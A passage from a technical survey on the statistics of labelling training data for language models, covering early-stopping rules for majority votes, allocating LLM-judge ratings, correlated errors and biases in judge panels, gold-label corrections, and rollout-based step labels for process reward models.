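| Estimated risk of a change at most 0.5% | 55.8% | 2.10% | −0.05 |
| Estimated risk of a change at most 5% | 72.5% | 7.85% | −1.45 |

The looser rules look like the better choice for a trainer. Adaptive-Consistency at 0.95 changed six of 2,000 winners without lowering accuracy. A 16-answer vote is only a sample, so changing a narrow winner can correct a mistake as well as introduce one.

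The last two rows come from a rule that uses the votes so far to estimate the chance that the full vote will end differently. Its estimates are too low because a handful of votes don't reliably show the underlying probabilities. With the limit set at 0.5%, the winner changed in 2.1% of cases.

A short argument gives the exact certificate's saving for long votes. If the most common answer leads the second by a margin $m$ in their true shares, its lead after $N$ answers is about $mN$, and the vote is settled when this equals the $B - N$ answers still to come. That happens at $N = B/(1+m)$, so the share saved is

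$$\frac{m}{1+m}$$

This saving is 50% when the model always gives the same answer, 17% at a margin of 0.2, and zero at a tie. On a public collection with 10,000 answers per problem from two Llama-3 models, the saving for the largest votes levelled off at about 40% for one model and 47% for the other on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the harder competition problems of MATH, it was about 16% and 26%.

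For reasoning models, the gap between exact and loose rules is wider. Qwen3-14B answered 100 competition problems 32 times each, in two separate runs. The exact certificate cut 45% of the calls and 42% of the generated tokens. The share of tokens is lower because problems with long answers tend to be settled later. Adaptive-Consistency at 0.95 cut 84.5% of the calls and 78% of the tokens without changing any winner, since on most problems the first four answers agreed. Contested problems were rare in this test, so it is weak evidence of how the rules perform on them.

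Stopping early saves samples but can take longer. In a test with live generation, requesting all 16 answers at once was 2.2 to 3.2 times faster than requesting them four at a time and stopping with the exact certificate. Labelling many prompts in parallel recovers part of the lost time, as it does for best-arm procedures. When training rewards agreement with the vote, stopping early may not save any samples, because every sampled answer is also used in the update and a shorter vote means a smaller group.

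### Certificates for the most frequent answer

The exact certificate only says who will win this particular vote of 16. A stronger claim is that the winner is the answer the model would give most often if it were sampled forever. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, bound the chance of getting this wrong. With $n$ independent answers, $k$ possible answers and a margin $\delta$ between the two most frequent ones, it is at most

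$$(k-1)\,e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

For ten possible answers and a margin of $\delta = 0.2$, the bound requires 260 samples to keep the error at 5%. As before, the bound grows with the inverse square of the margin and overstates the number of samples needed. The difficulty depends on $\delta^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2 = p_1 + p_2 - \delta^2$ and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the top two answers. A margin of 0.2 is easier to detect between 30% and 10% ($\sigma^2 = 0.36$) than between 60% and 40% ($\sigma^2 = 0.96$), because fewer votes go to the runner-up by chance.

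Nobody knows the margin beforehand, so Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also give a sequential version, the Martingale Majority Certificate, which uses two of the betting tests (e-values) described earlier. In one test, the bet is on the current leader against the runner-up. In the other, it is on the leader against all the remaining answers combined, which avoids a separate test for each of them when there may be hundreds. The procedure names the leader and runner-up before each new answer arrives, so that the answer can't influence which bet it settles. Sampling stops when the winnings in both tests are large enough.

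Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, object that this lumping makes the test too strict. Suppose a model gives one answer 24% of the time and another 10%, and the other 66% is spread over dozens of rare answers. The first answer is the most frequent, but the second bettor is betting on 24% against a combined 66% and will almost always lose. Ota and colleagues prove that for a family of such cases the earlier certificate succeeds no more often than its permitted error rate, say 5%, however long sampling continues.

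Their own test, published in May 2026, checks a target answer that the user names in advance. For a permitted error $\varepsilon$ it works as follows:

1. Bet on the target against the current runner-up. A vote for the target multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda$, a vote for the runner-up by $1-\lambda$, and any other vote leaves it alone. (The test averages over several stakes $\lambda$.)
2. Compute a lower limit on the target's true share that holds at every look.
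3. Compute an upper limit on the share of any answer that hasn't appeared yet. After $t$ answers it is the smallest $u$ for which $(1-u)^t/u \le \varepsilon/3$.
4. Stop when the wealth reaches $3/\varepsilon$ and the lower limit in step 2 exceeds the upper limit in step 3.

When $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the wealth has to reach 60. At a stake of 0.5, a vote of 14 to 2 is enough. Step 3 deals with an answer that is more common than the target but has not come up yet. Its share could still be up to 24% after 20 answers and up to 6.6% after 100.

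The expected number of samples depends on the margin and on the target's share but not on how many different answers exist. In a simulation meant to resemble a language model's answers, CITE certified the target in 93% of runs within 512 samples, after about 234 on average, while the Martingale Majority Certificate did so in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 samples. On real answers, the gap between the two methods depended on the task. On an olympiad-style science benchmark, where the model gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 different answers per problem, CITE certified about twice as many cases as the Martingale Majority Certificate with 1,024 samples. On emergency-room triage questions, where answers are concentrated, the two were close, and with the model Qwen3-30B CITE needed a dozen samples on average.

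However, the target has to be fixed before the counted samples are drawn, for example from a separate pilot batch. Ota and colleagues leave open whether a target chosen along the way could be certified as quickly. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (November 2026) avoids this restriction by running one betting test per answer and certifying the answer whose test finishes first. It reports higher accuracy than CITE at a lower average token cost. But it certifies that an answer has more than half of the model's votes, so it again could not certify the answer with 24%. A reward model sets the size of the bets, and a bad one slows the method down but doesn't invalidate the certificate.

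All of these tests assume independent answers, but answers may be correlated if, for example, every run starts from the same retrieved document. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) examines what the tests control in that case. The model may agree with itself when given that document but disagree when given another, so it is unclear which case the certificate describes.

### When a rule may refuse

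*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of giving up on a question to the usual choice between stopping and continuing. The user sets a budget and a target error rate. The rule samples answers and tracks the gap between the observed shares of the two most common answers, minus an allowance for noise. If this lower estimate clears a threshold, sampling continues until there is a run of identical answers, and the rule then returns the most common answer overall. If the estimate hasn't cleared the threshold after a set number of samples, the rule checks whether the rest of the budget could settle the question. If so, it uses the whole budget and returns the most common answer. Otherwise it returns no answer.

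Refusing has the same appeal as discarding undecided pairs did earlier, but the version with a proof needs far too many samples for small budgets. With a threshold of 0.1, certifying a gap takes about 21,800 samples when the true gap is 0.2, 1,960 when it is 0.4, and 199 when it is 0.8. For real models, Liu and colleagues therefore use an allowance of two standard errors, which has no guarantee.

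They replayed this version and its rivals on 16 stored answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 80 questions from GSM8K and 80 from MATH.

| Rule | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: samples | MATH: accuracy | MATH: samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 81.2% | 1 | 48.8% | 1 |
| Fixed vote of 8 | 88.8% | 8 | 70.0% | 8 |
| Fixed vote of 16 | 88.8% | 16 | 73.8% | 16 |
| Early stopping, windows of 2 | 88.8% | 2.8 | 70.0% | 3.7 |
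| Early stopping, windows of 3 | 88.8% | 4.3 | 73.8% | 6.0 |
| Martingale Majority Certificate | 88.8% | 15.8 | 73.8% | 15.8 |
| BARS, on the questions it answers | 93.8% (of 81.2%) | 6.2 | 82.5% (of 50%) | 7.8 |

The Martingale Majority Certificate saved almost no samples because 16 answers are rarely enough to meet its guarantee. Among the rules that always answer, the simplest did best. It waits for three identical answers in a window, and it matched the full vote on both sets with well under half the samples.

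The full vote would have got most of the questions that BARS refused right. On MATH, it would have got 26 of the 40 refused questions right (65%), compared with 33 of the 40 that BARS answered. On GSM8K, it would have got 10 of the 15 refused questions right. With 80 questions per set, the confidence intervals for BARS and the full votes overlap.

A trainer can compare the two approaches by the labels each produces from a fixed number of samples. On MATH, 1,000 samples are enough to label about 166 questions with windows of three, 122 correctly and 43 wrongly. With the same number of samples, BARS covers 129 questions and labels 64 of them, 53 correctly and 11 wrongly. BARS lowers the share of wrong labels from 26% to 17.5%, but it produces less than half as many correct ones. As in the worked example with 6,400 rollouts, the choice depends on how much harm a wrong label does.

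Liu and colleagues also ran successive rejects and sequential halving on simulated votes. With 200 samples and a gap of 0.05 or less, both picked the wrong answer 35–44% of the time, compared with 21–33% for a plain vote. These procedures lose their advantage in a vote because each new sample comes from the model's whole distribution of answers, so the trainer can't restrict it to the top two.

A trainer can still choose which questions to spend samples on. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, by Feng, Alonso and colleagues, introduces Blend-ASC, a voting method that allocates samples dynamically. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proposes a two-stage version, which uses a small pilot batch for each question to get a first estimate of its margin, then divides the remaining budget based on those estimates.

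### The most frequent answer can be wrong

None of these rules checks whether the winning answer is correct. If a model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time and the right one 30%, even a perfect certificate confirms the wrong one. According to *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates*, voting is "blind to systematic bias", and detecting that bias requires external labels. Ota and colleagues and Liu and colleagues state the same limit for their own methods.

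In Li and Li's experiments on the public MATH answers, increasing the number of votes for Llama-3-70B from 16 to 1,024 raised the share of cases with at least one correct answer from 80% to 95%. The accuracy of the vote stayed near 60%, because a wrong answer was already more popular in the cases where the extra samples turned up a correct one.

So a vote's accuracy depends on how the wrong answers are spread as well as on how many there are. Li and Li calculate an extreme example with 16 votes, in which a single answer is right 30% of the time and not valid 10% of the time. The vote is right 7.4% of the time if the other 60% all go to one wrong answer, and 88.7% of the time if they are spread evenly over 32 wrong answers.

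This suggests that varying the input can turn some systematic error into sampling error, because the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. Li and Li tried it on a task where a model sorts 16 words. Shuffling the words before each call raised the vote's accuracy from 57% to 79%, while the accuracy of single answers barely changed. It worked less well on MMLU-Pro, where an early test found a gain of about 6 points, but a test on 768 fresh questions found a gain of 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.6 to +2.1. The order of the input probably causes many of the errors in word sorting, which isn't the case for most questions.

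### Judging the noisiest responses again

When a judge gives scores instead of picking answers, the trainer can choose which response to score next. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, start from the observation that some responses get nearly the same score every time and others don't. They want to keep the largest error among all the average scores as small as possible. If response $i$ has score variance $\sigma_i^2$ and has received $n_i$ scores, its average has a variance of $\sigma_i^2/n_i$. Their rule always scores the response for which this is highest, which leads to

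$$n_i \approx B\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

for a budget of $B$ scores. Take ten responses, one with a variance of 1 and nine with a variance of 0.1. With 190 scores, the rule gives 100 to the noisy response and 10 to each of the others, so every average has a standard error of 0.1. An even split gives each response 19 scores and leaves the noisy one with a standard error of 0.23. Getting that down to 0.1 with an even split would take 1,000 scores.

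The variances are unknown, so the practical version first scores every response equally often and then uses upper estimates of the variances. Saha and colleagues tested it on 1,000 prompt–response pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. Two judge models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, had already rated each pair 30 times on each of four qualities, and the test drew at random from these stored ratings.

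| Judge and quality | Even split, 50,000 ratings | Adaptive, 50,000 ratings | Even split, 100,000 ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano, helpfulness | 0.413 | 0.265 | 0.291 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, correctness | 0.451 | 0.300 | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correctness | 0.420 | 0.296 | 0.310 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | 0.383 | 0.314 | 0.265 |

The numbers are the largest errors in the average scores. Saha and colleagues conclude that their method needs about half as many ratings as an even split. It matched or beat an even split with twice the budget in only four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, though it always beat an even split with the same budget.

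These budgets are large, with 50,000 ratings for 1,000 pairs averaging 50 per pair. The first 20 or so per pair went into the warm-up, during which the method just splits ratings evenly. The result also depends on a tuning parameter. With a badly chosen value, the method's advantage had nearly disappeared by 50,000 ratings. DeepSeek-AI drew four verdicts per pair for its preference data, which is too few for a warm-up of this kind.

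*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several judges with different prices. For each response, the best plan is to use only the judge with the lowest product of cost and variance. If one judge costs ten times as much as another but has a quarter of the variance, its product is 2.5 times as high, so the cheaper judge is better. For the price of one verdict from the expensive judge, you can average ten from the cheaper one, which cuts the cheaper judge's variance to a tenth.

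This relies on the assumption that every judge is right on average. Without it the rule can go badly wrong. A judge run at temperature 0 has almost no variance, so it would win the comparison at nearly any price, however biased it was. In a replay with three judges on HelpSteer2, the adaptive method beat an even split, but the errors levelled off above zero as the budget grew. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judges' average scores may differ from the reference scores, which would be a systematic error. (They set all three prices equal in this replay, so it didn't test the trade-off between price and noise.)

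### Scoring everything well or finding the best

Saha and colleagues point out that their aim differs from best-arm identification, and the two aims can call for very different allocations. Suppose three responses have true scores of 8, 7.5 and 3, and the judge's scores have a variance of 0.25 for the first two and 4 for the third. Allocating 90 scores in proportion to variance gives 80 to the third response and 5 to each of the others. This estimates the third response's score precisely, even though it is far below the other two, but ranks the second response above the first about 6% of the time. Giving 10 scores to the third and 40 to each of the others makes a wrong choice of best response very unlikely.

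The right allocation depends on how the training method uses the scores. Allocation by variance suits GRPO better than DPO, because GRPO uses every response's reward, while DPO needs only a clear winner and loser.

*Duel-Evolve* (2026) is designed to find the best candidate from pairwise comparisons, which it chooses by Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution for each candidate's strength, draws one random value from each distribution, and favors the candidates with the highest draws. Weak candidates rarely draw the highest values, so they get few comparisons, but a candidate that has hardly been tested has a wide distribution and is still sometimes chosen. If two candidates' estimated strengths are 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the weaker one draws the higher value 8% of the time. Once both standard deviations have fallen to 0.25, this happens about once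 in 400 draws. The method therefore shifts comparisons toward the close contenders without a fixed schedule of eliminations. Like every method in this section, it can only find the candidate that is best according to its source of comparisons.

### More solutions or more verifications

Without an exact checker, a trainer can spend the budget on sampling more solutions and taking a vote, or on having a model verify each solution several times. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues studied this choice in *When To Solve, When To Verify* (April 2025). Verification usually needed at least 32 samples per solution. If a verification is as long as a solution, four solutions with 32 verifications each use as much compute as a vote among 132 solutions.

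This depends heavily on the quality of the verifier. A stronger verifier matched a weaker one with up to 16 times less compute, and the square law would predict savings of that size. By the approximation used earlier for judges, a verifier that is right 60% of the time needs about 65 verdicts to bring the error of their majority down to 5%, while one that is right 80% of the time needs about 5. If a better verifier is available at a few times the price, switching to it is probably better than buying more verdicts from the old one.

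## Audits of judge models: repeated verdicts and shared errors

The estimates of 65 and 5 verdicts assume that a judge's errors are independent, so that a second verdict on the same pair adds as much information as the first. Audits of judge models test how closely judges meet this assumption.

### How stable one judge's verdicts are

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good responses 50 times each, at temperature 1 and in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common one. Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 verdicts and counted how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched it 86.6% of the time.

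| Pairs | Verdicts against the majority | Verdicts needed for a 90% match | Verdicts needed for a 95% match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 29 | 13.6% | 3 | 11 |
| 14 easy pairs | 2.9% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 hard pairs | 23.6% | 15 | more than 50 |

The hard pairs vary widely around their average. If 23.6% of verdicts went against the majority on every hard pair, a vote of 15 would match the majority about 99% of the time, not 90%. A few near-ties probably account for most of the mismatches.

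The study scores each verdict by whether it matches the judge's own majority, which can be wrong, so a judge that always picked the worse response would score 100% with a single verdict. The two judges' majorities agreed on only 22 of the 29 pairs, so at least one judge's majority must be wrong on each of the other seven. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority in 5 of 20 cases. Repeating the original prompt 50 times would not have revealed either problem.

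### Effective votes

An auditor needs gold labels to find out what repeated votes reveal about the truth. The auditor scores each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The error correlation, $\rho$, is the correlation between two voters' scores across many response pairs. At $\rho = 0$, one voter's mistake on a pair gives no information about whether the other is also wrong. At $\rho = 1$, both are wrong on exactly the same pairs.

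Suppose each of $n$ votes is wrong with probability $e$, and any two votes have the same correlation. The variance of their average error is then

$$\frac{e(1-e)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

because the sum contains $n$ variances of $e(1-e)$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho e(1-e)$. For independent votes the bracket equals 1. So $n$ correlated votes have the same variance as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

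independent ones. This number of effective votes can never exceed $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.2, even a thousand votes are worth fewer than five.

Votes from one model can be highly correlated even if the trainer samples each one afresh, because the judge may have a 95% chance of being right on one pair and 5% on another. If the votes are independent once the pair is fixed, their correlation $\rho$ is the variance of these chances across pairs, divided by $e(1-e)$. A high $\rho$ therefore means that most of the error is systematic for each pair.

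The formula describes the variance of an average and doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula is exact only if all judges' errors have the same variance.

### What panels of judges are worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli took the majority label of 100 human annotators as the correct answer for each of the 1,000 items. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

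All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of these. If their errors were independent, the rate would be about 0.02%. The three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different companies, so mixing providers helped little. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. More elaborate ways of combining the votes, including some that used the gold labels to set weights, closed at most 11% of the shortfall in accuracy.

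Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built a panel of ten judges by pairing each of five small open models with two prompts. They compared the panel's verdicts with the reference labels of RewardBench v2, a benchmark of response pairs. They also tested a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5).

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, instead sampled the same model several times at temperature 0.7. They tested it on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 response pairs designed to mislead judges.

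| Votes | Items and source of truth | $\rho$ | Effective votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine judges (Kohli) | 1,000 sentence pairs, 100 annotators each | 0.391 | 2.18 |
| The same nine judges | 1,000 RewardBench pairs, benchmark labels | 0.440 | 1.99 |
| Ten judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 1,133 RewardBench v2 pairs, benchmark labels | 0.206 | 3.51 |
| Three stronger judges | 400 of the RewardBench v2 pairs | 0.56 | 1.41 |
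| Five votes from one Qwen3 model (Yang and colleagues) | 419 LLMBar pairs, benchmark labels | 0.944–0.972 | 1.02–1.05 |
| Five votes from one MiniMax model | The same LLMBar pairs | 0.664–0.706 | 1.31–1.37 |

At a correlation of 0.95, any number of repeated votes from one model is worth at most 1.05 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of the LLMBar pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

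A larger number of effective votes doesn't by itself make a panel more accurate. The three stronger judges amounted to only 1.41 effective votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the ten small-model judges on the same 400 pairs (counting ties as wrong). Adding the five small models, with one prompt each, to six strong judges raised the effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below that of the best three. For a trainer, the judges' accuracy matters first, and their correlation then determines whether more votes are worth adding.

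### Why a test stops too early

A statistical test that counts correlated votes as independent overstates the evidence. Hossain and colleagues show this by testing whether the judges favor the reference answers over the rejected ones, with ten votes on each of 100 pairs. The z-score is 2.03, which is significant at the 5% level, if every vote counts as a separate observation, but 1.52, which isn't significant, if each pair counts as one. Over many such samples from one category of the benchmark, the test found a significant difference 79% of the time when it counted votes separately and 52% when it counted pairs.

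The reference answers are better in this example, so the first method reaches the right conclusion, but with too much confidence. If the two sets of responses were equally good, it would produce false alarms about 25% of the time instead of the nominal 5%, because at a correlation of 0.206 and ten votes per pair, the true variance is 2.85 times what the test assumes.

Unlike the fixed-size test above, a sequential test also uses the overstated evidence to decide when to stop. The lead-of-8 rule is the version of Wald's test for a judge that is right 60% of the time. The table shows what this rule would do if the 60% were an average over pairs and the judge's chance of being right on each pair followed a beta distribution. Yang and colleagues used the same distribution to predict the accuracy of repeated votes, and their predictions were always off by less than two percentage points.

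| Correlation of errors | Wrong labels | Average verdicts per pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.8% | 37 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 27 |
| 0.4 | 37% | 20 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 9 |

As the correlation rises, the test stops sooner and is wrong more often. Waiting longer wouldn't help, because at a correlation of 0.2 the judge is wrong more often than right on about a third of the pairs, and even an unlimited vote would get those pairs wrong. With a judge like Qwen3, it makes more sense to draw one verdict in each order and use the rest of the budget on new pairs.

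### What swapping the order corrects

One source of shared error is the position of a response in the prompt. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations with human preference labels, showing each pair of responses in both orders. The first position's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Two of the judges had a position bias above 10 points and a test–retest reliability above 0.95, so they repeated the same biased verdicts almost every time.

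The favored position can also change with the prompt's layout. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When forced to choose, the judges picked the same position in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article, which was the first summary if the article came before the pair and the second if it came after.

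The usual correction for position bias is to ask for a verdict in each order and average the two. If a judge's preference is the sum of a quality difference and a fixed bias toward the first position, the bias favors each response once and cancels out. If the verdict changes with the order, the pair becomes a tie. Averaging can't rank two responses when the judge has no preference between them apart from their order. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a judge that chose the first response in more than 99% of matched swaps, so averaging would leave almost every pair tied.

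Shuffling the order of the responses before each verdict also cancels the judge's position preference on average. But it turns the preference into sampling error, so removing it takes more verdicts than with a matched swap.

Zarei and colleagues also let the judges answer "equal" and had them assess each summary against separate criteria before deciding. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Part of the reduction comes from pairs that a judge now calls equal in both orders, and a trainer would have to discard those pairs.

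*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that removing a judge's position bias leaves other biases in place and may not improve its agreement with human ratings.

### Length preferences

Swapping the order of two responses can't correct a judge's preference for length, because the longer response is still longer. In the tests by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. They then had the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, and the longer summary's share fell to 57%. They had no gold labels, so some of the longer summaries may have won because they were better.

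Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, with correlations of about 0.01 or less for every judge. The two audits used different judges, tasks and prompts, so a trainer can't assume either result applies to a new labelling job.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two tests to separate length from quality. In the first, the judge compares an answer with an expanded version that adds no substance. In the second, it compares a complete answer with a truncated one. Three of the five judges preferred the expanded version in the first test but usually chose the complete answer in the second. Claude slightly preferred the shorter version in the first test and chose the complete answer 96% of the time in the second.

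The kind of extra text also affects verdicts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that judges penalized obvious filler, but several rewarded empty clauses that sounded authoritative. A correction based only on word count would not account for this difference.

### When the model ranks its own responses

The judges so far were separate from the model being trained. In self-rewarding training, a model writes several responses to each prompt, ranks them itself and trains on the ranking. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) studied this with Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of about 7 billion parameters. They ranked five responses per prompt by the shift $s(y)$ from the DPO loss, because models of this size did poorly when asked for written verdicts. Even so, the models ranked the better of two responses first at most about 70% of the time.

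The rankings also changed between rounds of training. With plain self-rewarding, two successive versions of the Llama-3 model ordered only 39% of response pairs the same way, fewer than the 50% expected from random rankings.

CREAM uses this agreement rate to soften the labels. If two successive versions agree on a share $C$ of the pairs, each preference pair gets a weight of $C$ in its original order and $1 - C$ in reverse. Agreement rose to 73% in the first round and 92% in the second. Ranking accuracy also improved but stayed at or below about 70%, which suggests that successive versions shared many of their errors.

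The softer labels still helped training. After two rounds, the Llama-2 model's average score on five question-answering tests fell from 49.4% to 40.1% with plain self-rewarding and rose to 50.5% with CREAM. Llama-3's score rose from 80.2% to 80.7% with plain self-rewarding and to 83.4% with CREAM.

### Spending part of the budget on gold labels

A sample of gold labels can reveal the errors that a judge repeats. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, first published in November 2025, use such a sample to correct a judge that marks responses as correct or incorrect. The gold labels give estimates of two rates: the share $q_1$ of correct responses that the judge accepts and the share $q_0$ of incorrect responses that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share $\hat p$ of all responses, the corrected estimate of the share that is really correct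 is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If half of the responses are correct, it accepts $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 60\%$ of all responses. From this acceptance rate, the formula recovers the true share of correct responses, $(0.6 + 0.7 - 1)/0.6 = 50\%$.

The correction requires the judge to do better than chance, meaning that $q_0 + q_1$ exceeds 1. The two rates must also be the same for the gold-labelled responses as for the rest, although the share of correct responses may differ. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on what it reads and can't in general be carried over from one AI agent to another. A trainer would therefore need to recheck the rates as the model being trained changes.

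Measuring the rates precisely takes many gold labels. Lee and colleagues estimate that, if this judge accepts 30% of responses, about 200 labels are enough for a confidence interval narrower than 0.1. But by the formula, a 30% acceptance rate implies that no response is correct. If half the responses are correct, their variance formula gives an interval about 0.18 wide with 200 gold labels split evenly between correct and incorrect responses. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 takes about 640 labels.

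A trainer could instead ignore the judge and estimate the share of correct responses directly from gold labels, which would take only about 380 labels. The judge in this example is too inaccurate to reduce that number. If both rates are equal, they must exceed about 85% for the correction to improve on the direct estimate. None of seven judges met the corresponding condition on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on model responses, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

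Other methods combine judge scores and human labels differently. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) estimates that a judge whose scores have a squared correlation of 0.4 with human ratings makes a sample of human labels as informative as one about 1.5 times as large. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) has people check randomly chosen items as the data come in. In simulations, the method's statistical guarantee held each time the results were checked, even when the judges were biased or the correlation between their errors rose from 0.16 to 0.82. Its validity depends on choosing items at random, and a bad judge only increases the number of human labels it needs.

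All of these methods correct an overall rate but don't change individual labels. In the example above, a response that the judge accepts has a 75% chance of being correct, and the correction doesn't identify which accepted responses are wrong. A trainer can still use the measured error rate in variants of DPO that assume a certain share of labels are wrong.

Gold labels can improve individual labels by showing which judge to use. When Kohli repeated the sentence test on a second dataset, the best single judge was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the panel of nine. Kohli's estimate of the number of effective votes settled after about 200 gold-labelled items, so a sample of that size can also show whether a second judge is worth paying for.

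## Audits of step labels made from rollouts

A program that compares final answers can't check the steps that lead to them, so step labels have to come from paid human readers, a judge model, or rollouts. The labels are usually used to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution.

### From final answers to step labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, described the rollout method that much later work starts from:

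1. Split a solution into steps.
2. Cut it off after the step in question and let a model, called the completer, finish it $N$ times.
3. Compare each final answer with the reference answer and count the successes, $c$.
4. Turn the count into a label.

$$\text{soft label} = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

Three successes in eight rollouts give a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1. Wang, Li and colleagues ran eight rollouts per step on about 440,000 solutions. If solutions average six steps, that is about 21 million rollouts.

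A soft label estimates the completer's success rate from a given step. With 8 rollouts and a true rate of 50%, its standard error is 18 percentage points, and halving that takes four times as many rollouts, or 32. The success rate is the right measure for choosing which partial solution a model should continue from, but it is only a proxy for whether the step is correct, because a model can recover from a mistake or go wrong after a correct step.

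Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, train one model to predict both correctness and success rates. In their tests, a model trained only on correctness was better at detecting errors early in a solution, while one trained only on success rates was better at detecting late errors.

### The trap in hard labels

Hard labels rest on the assumption that a wrong step can't lead to a correct answer. Suppose a step is wrong, but the completer still reaches the right answer 5% of the time, by noticing the mistake or by luck. The chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.95^N$, which is 0.34 for 8 rollouts and 0.96 for 64, so adding rollouts makes the wrong step more likely to be labeled correct.

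Too few rollouts cause the opposite error. The last column of the table shows this error for a correct step from which the completer succeeds 30% of the time.

| Rollouts per step | Wrong step labelled correct | Correct step labelled wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 19% | 24% |
| 8 | 34% | 6% |
| 16 | 56% | 0.3% |
| 64 | 96% | under 0.1% |

If both kinds of step are equally common, the total error is lowest at about six rollouts.

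A threshold that grows with $N$ would avoid this failure in the example. Requiring 10 successes in 64 rollouts would mislabel fewer than 1% of either kind of step. But on a harder problem, the completer might succeed only 5% of the time even after a correct step. The correct and wrong steps would then produce the same distribution of success counts, so no threshold could separate them, and this part of the error is systematic.

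Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand to check labels made from rollouts. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at 4 rollouts, with a margin of error of about five points. Hard labels became less accurate with more rollouts, which the researchers attribute to false positives, while soft labels kept moving closer to the human labels. Process reward models trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

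### Searching for the first error

Labelling every step of a 16-step solution with 8 rollouts each takes 128 rollouts. Steps after the first error aren't needed for training, so Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, find that error by binary search. Their method is called OmegaPRM. If a solution ends in a wrong answer and first goes wrong in step 5, the search should run like this:

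1. Run 8 rollouts from the end of step 8. None succeeds, so the error is in steps 1 to 8.
2. Run 8 from the end of step 4. Some succeed, so it is in steps 5 to 8.
3. Run 8 from the end of step 6. None succeeds, so it is in step 5 or 6.
4. Run 8 from the end of step 5. None succeeds, so it is in step 5.

That takes 4 probes instead of 16, and 32 rollouts instead of 128. A simpler shortcut is to scan from the start and stop at the first step with no successes, which takes about 8 probes on average if the error is equally likely to be at any step.

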